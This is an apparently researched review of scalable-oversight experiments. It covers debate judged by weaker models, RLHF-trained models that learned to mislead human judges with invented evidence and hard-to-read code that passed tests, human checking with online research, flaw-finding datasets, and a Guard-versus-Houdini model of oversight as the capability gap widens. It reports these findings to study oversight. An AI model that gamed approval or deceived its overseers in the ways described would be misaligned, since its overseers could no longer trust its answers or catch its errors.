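Much of the benefit of debate depended on hiding the story from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. When the debaters could see an article that the judges couldn't, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering alone. But every judge did better by reading the article than by judging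 the debate.

On text-only tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

This difference makes sense because a judge who lacks the text can only guess, and a verified quotation supplies the missing fact in a form that takes little skill to check. For a judge who lacks skill, a debate supplies more reasoning, but assessing it may be no easier than solving the problem. People who supervise very capable AI will probably lack skill as well as information, so the smaller gains seen with less skilled judges are the better guide to how much debate would help them. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could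 invent a story that fits the wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the model's preferred answer. Judges accepted a lone consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they rejected many more wrong answers but also more correct ones. On the text-only tasks, the model's preferred answer was correct 84% of the time. At that rate, a method that makes judges reject an extra 5% of correct answers must catch an extra 26% of wrong ones to keep overall accuracy the same. Debate can therefore be safer even if it is no more accurate overall.

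Having the model judges write out their reasoning before deciding either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy, and three rounds of debate worked no better than one. The study didn't give each method the same amount of compute, although a debate takes many more model calls than a direct answer.

### Training on human approval

In the debate experiments, a wrong answer came from a model that had been told to argue for it or had made a natural mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied errors that survive training against a judge in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually through a reward model that imitates their ratings.

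The researchers trained small, 7-billion-parameter models to answer QuALITY questions and write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly ran a few simple tests.

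Then 35 people judged answers to the questions and ten students judged the programs. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows their false-positive rates on problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Because both rates cover the same problems, a change in which problems the model failed doesn't explain the rise after training.

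| Training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. If people had kept accepting correct programs at the same rate, the rise in false positives would have lowered by 38% the odds that an accepted program was correct.

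The judges tried at least as hard with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the questions with both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the judges' tests, and their tangled structure made them harder to read. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently than the original, which sometimes defended one answer and ended up supporting another.

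Wen and colleagues trained their models on an imperfect stand-in for these people's verdicts, not on the verdicts themselves, and what the models learned still misled people. When they trained with the true measure of correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have caused the problem. However, these judges had little time, and the experiment doesn't show how experts without a time limit would have done.

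The study also gives a reason to be careful with planted errors. An earlier method for detecting bad code from a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' model.

### More time and outside sources

A natural response is to give people more time and let them look things up. Recchia and colleagues tried this in two trials, with two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose topics participants were unlikely to know, so that nobody could do well by answering familiar questions and deferring on the rest.

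In the first trial, 192 people answered four questions each, spending a median of about seven minutes per question. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning GPT-3.5. But the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to accept all of them. Showing participants an argument for each answer did not significantly change overall accuracy, although it helped on questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with model judges.

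In the second trial, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always accept GPT-4's answer | 75% |
| See GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research suggestions | 73% |
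| Research without any AI | 73% |

If participants spent as long as they were asked to, they did about 1,700 hours of checking, at a basic cost of around $89,000. The checking did no better than accepting every answer. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since a search that confirms part of an explanation can make all of it seem right. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't remove the effect.

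The last row of the table comes from only ten people, whose scores ranged widely. Two of them got about 90% right, more than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answer. A judge might therefore do better to investigate before seeing the model's answer, but ten people are too few to establish this. The research suggestions may also have been poor, as experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help. The errors in both trials were natural, and neither model had trained against the participants.

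Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found a similar pattern. When the AI was better at the task than the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better, the combination did better than either alone.

### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

A judge can reject a bad answer without finding what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built the five *FindTheFlaws* datasets to measure the difference between rejecting an answer and finding its error. The datasets contain solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with errors marked by experts. Some errors occurred naturally and others were planted by experts or models, but none came from training a model against a judge. The study gave each model one attempt and didn't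 compare how much effort models and people spent.

Models that detected flawed solutions about equally well sometimes differed a lot in how well they identified the flaw. On a set of hard science problems, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the error. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the fault in 40% of them, and human programmers found it in 26%. The programmers often disagreed with one another, so some of these faults may be matters of opinion.

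In debate and critique, a judge who accepts a correct conclusion for a bad reason rewards a bad argument. The same kind of argument may support a wrong conclusion on harder problems.

On medical questions, the best model found the same error as the experts 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a clinician working alone. People may therefore need AI judges in some fields because the AI is better at finding errors. The comparison is rough because it involved only one clinician and another model decided whether each description of an error matched the experts'.

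### Judges that share the model's errors

An AI judge may overlook the same errors that the generator makes. The most direct evidence is Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers were more lenient towards models that solve problems the way they do. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments provide weaker evidence, in that both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as less persuasive than its general ability would suggest. The researchers speculate that models prefer arguments from models in their own family, but they didn't test this separately.

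The CriticGPT experiments couldn't have revealed errors that CriticGPT and ChatGPT share. The two models started from the same trained network, so they might well overlook the same faults. But people had inserted the planted bugs and had already noticed the natural ones, so a fault that ChatGPT made and that both CriticGPT and people missed would appear in neither test set. McAleese and colleagues also warn that a critic may replace some human biases with its own, and a model trained on the resulting ratings could learn to exploit those biases.

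### A model of the widening gap

All of these experiments measure oversight at one or a few differences in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models what happens as the difference grows. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the model that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A player's rating at a particular oversight game is flat while the player is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line with its general ability, and flattens again when it can't improve further. The slope of the line can differ between the Guard and the Houdini.

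If the Guard leads by $L$ points, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-L/400}}.$$

If the game gives the Guard no advantage and both players' ratings rise point for point with general ability, a Guard 400 points weaker than the Houdini wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues use the model to study a version of Leike's plan in which each trusted AI helps to align a slightly stronger successor. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, closing a 400-point gap in one step works 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each works 76% of the time and both work 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 52%. Without the advantage, one step works 9% of the time and two steps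 work 6% of the time. A chain of overseers therefore helps only if the game favours the overseer. If the Houdini's rating rises faster than the Guard's, that advantage also shrinks with every step.

The best number of steps in this model is the one with the highest chance of success, regardless of how much time or compute the steps take. A developer with a limited budget might choose fewer.

Recchia and colleagues report that debate did comparatively well in this work. More capable judges won more often, and stronger debaters didn't make judges lose more often. But the questions stayed equally difficult, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

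### Whether stronger models fool people more

Automatic verifiers accept more wrong answers from stronger generators, as Zhou and colleagues found with language-model judges and Iyengar found with test suites. The evidence for people is less direct, because none of the human trials covered here compared weaker and stronger generators on the same problems. Wen and colleagues came closest, but their models barely improved at the task. Their study instead showed that training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing even when the generator is no more capable.

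Still, the same thing probably happens with people, because they rely on some of the same clues, such as contradictions. In Recchia and colleagues' first trial, people gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions that GPT-3.5 had originally got wrong. In 40 of these, they succeeded by getting the model to contradict itself, by piecing together what it told them, or both. A stronger model would contradict itself less often, so people would have fewer of these clues.

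For reward models, Iyengar could largely remove the effect by resetting the threshold for acceptance. The threshold can also be raised for people who report their confidence. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts that human judges gave with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94%, and 65% of the questions remained. But Bowman and colleagues' participants were wrong on 19% of the MMLU questions where their combined vote was most confident. Training a model for approval can make raising the threshold even less effective. After Wen and colleagues' training, people accepted more wrong answers to reading questions with complete confidence, and no threshold would exclude those. With programs, most of the additional mistakes came at 75% confidence, so a stricter threshold would still have caught many of them.
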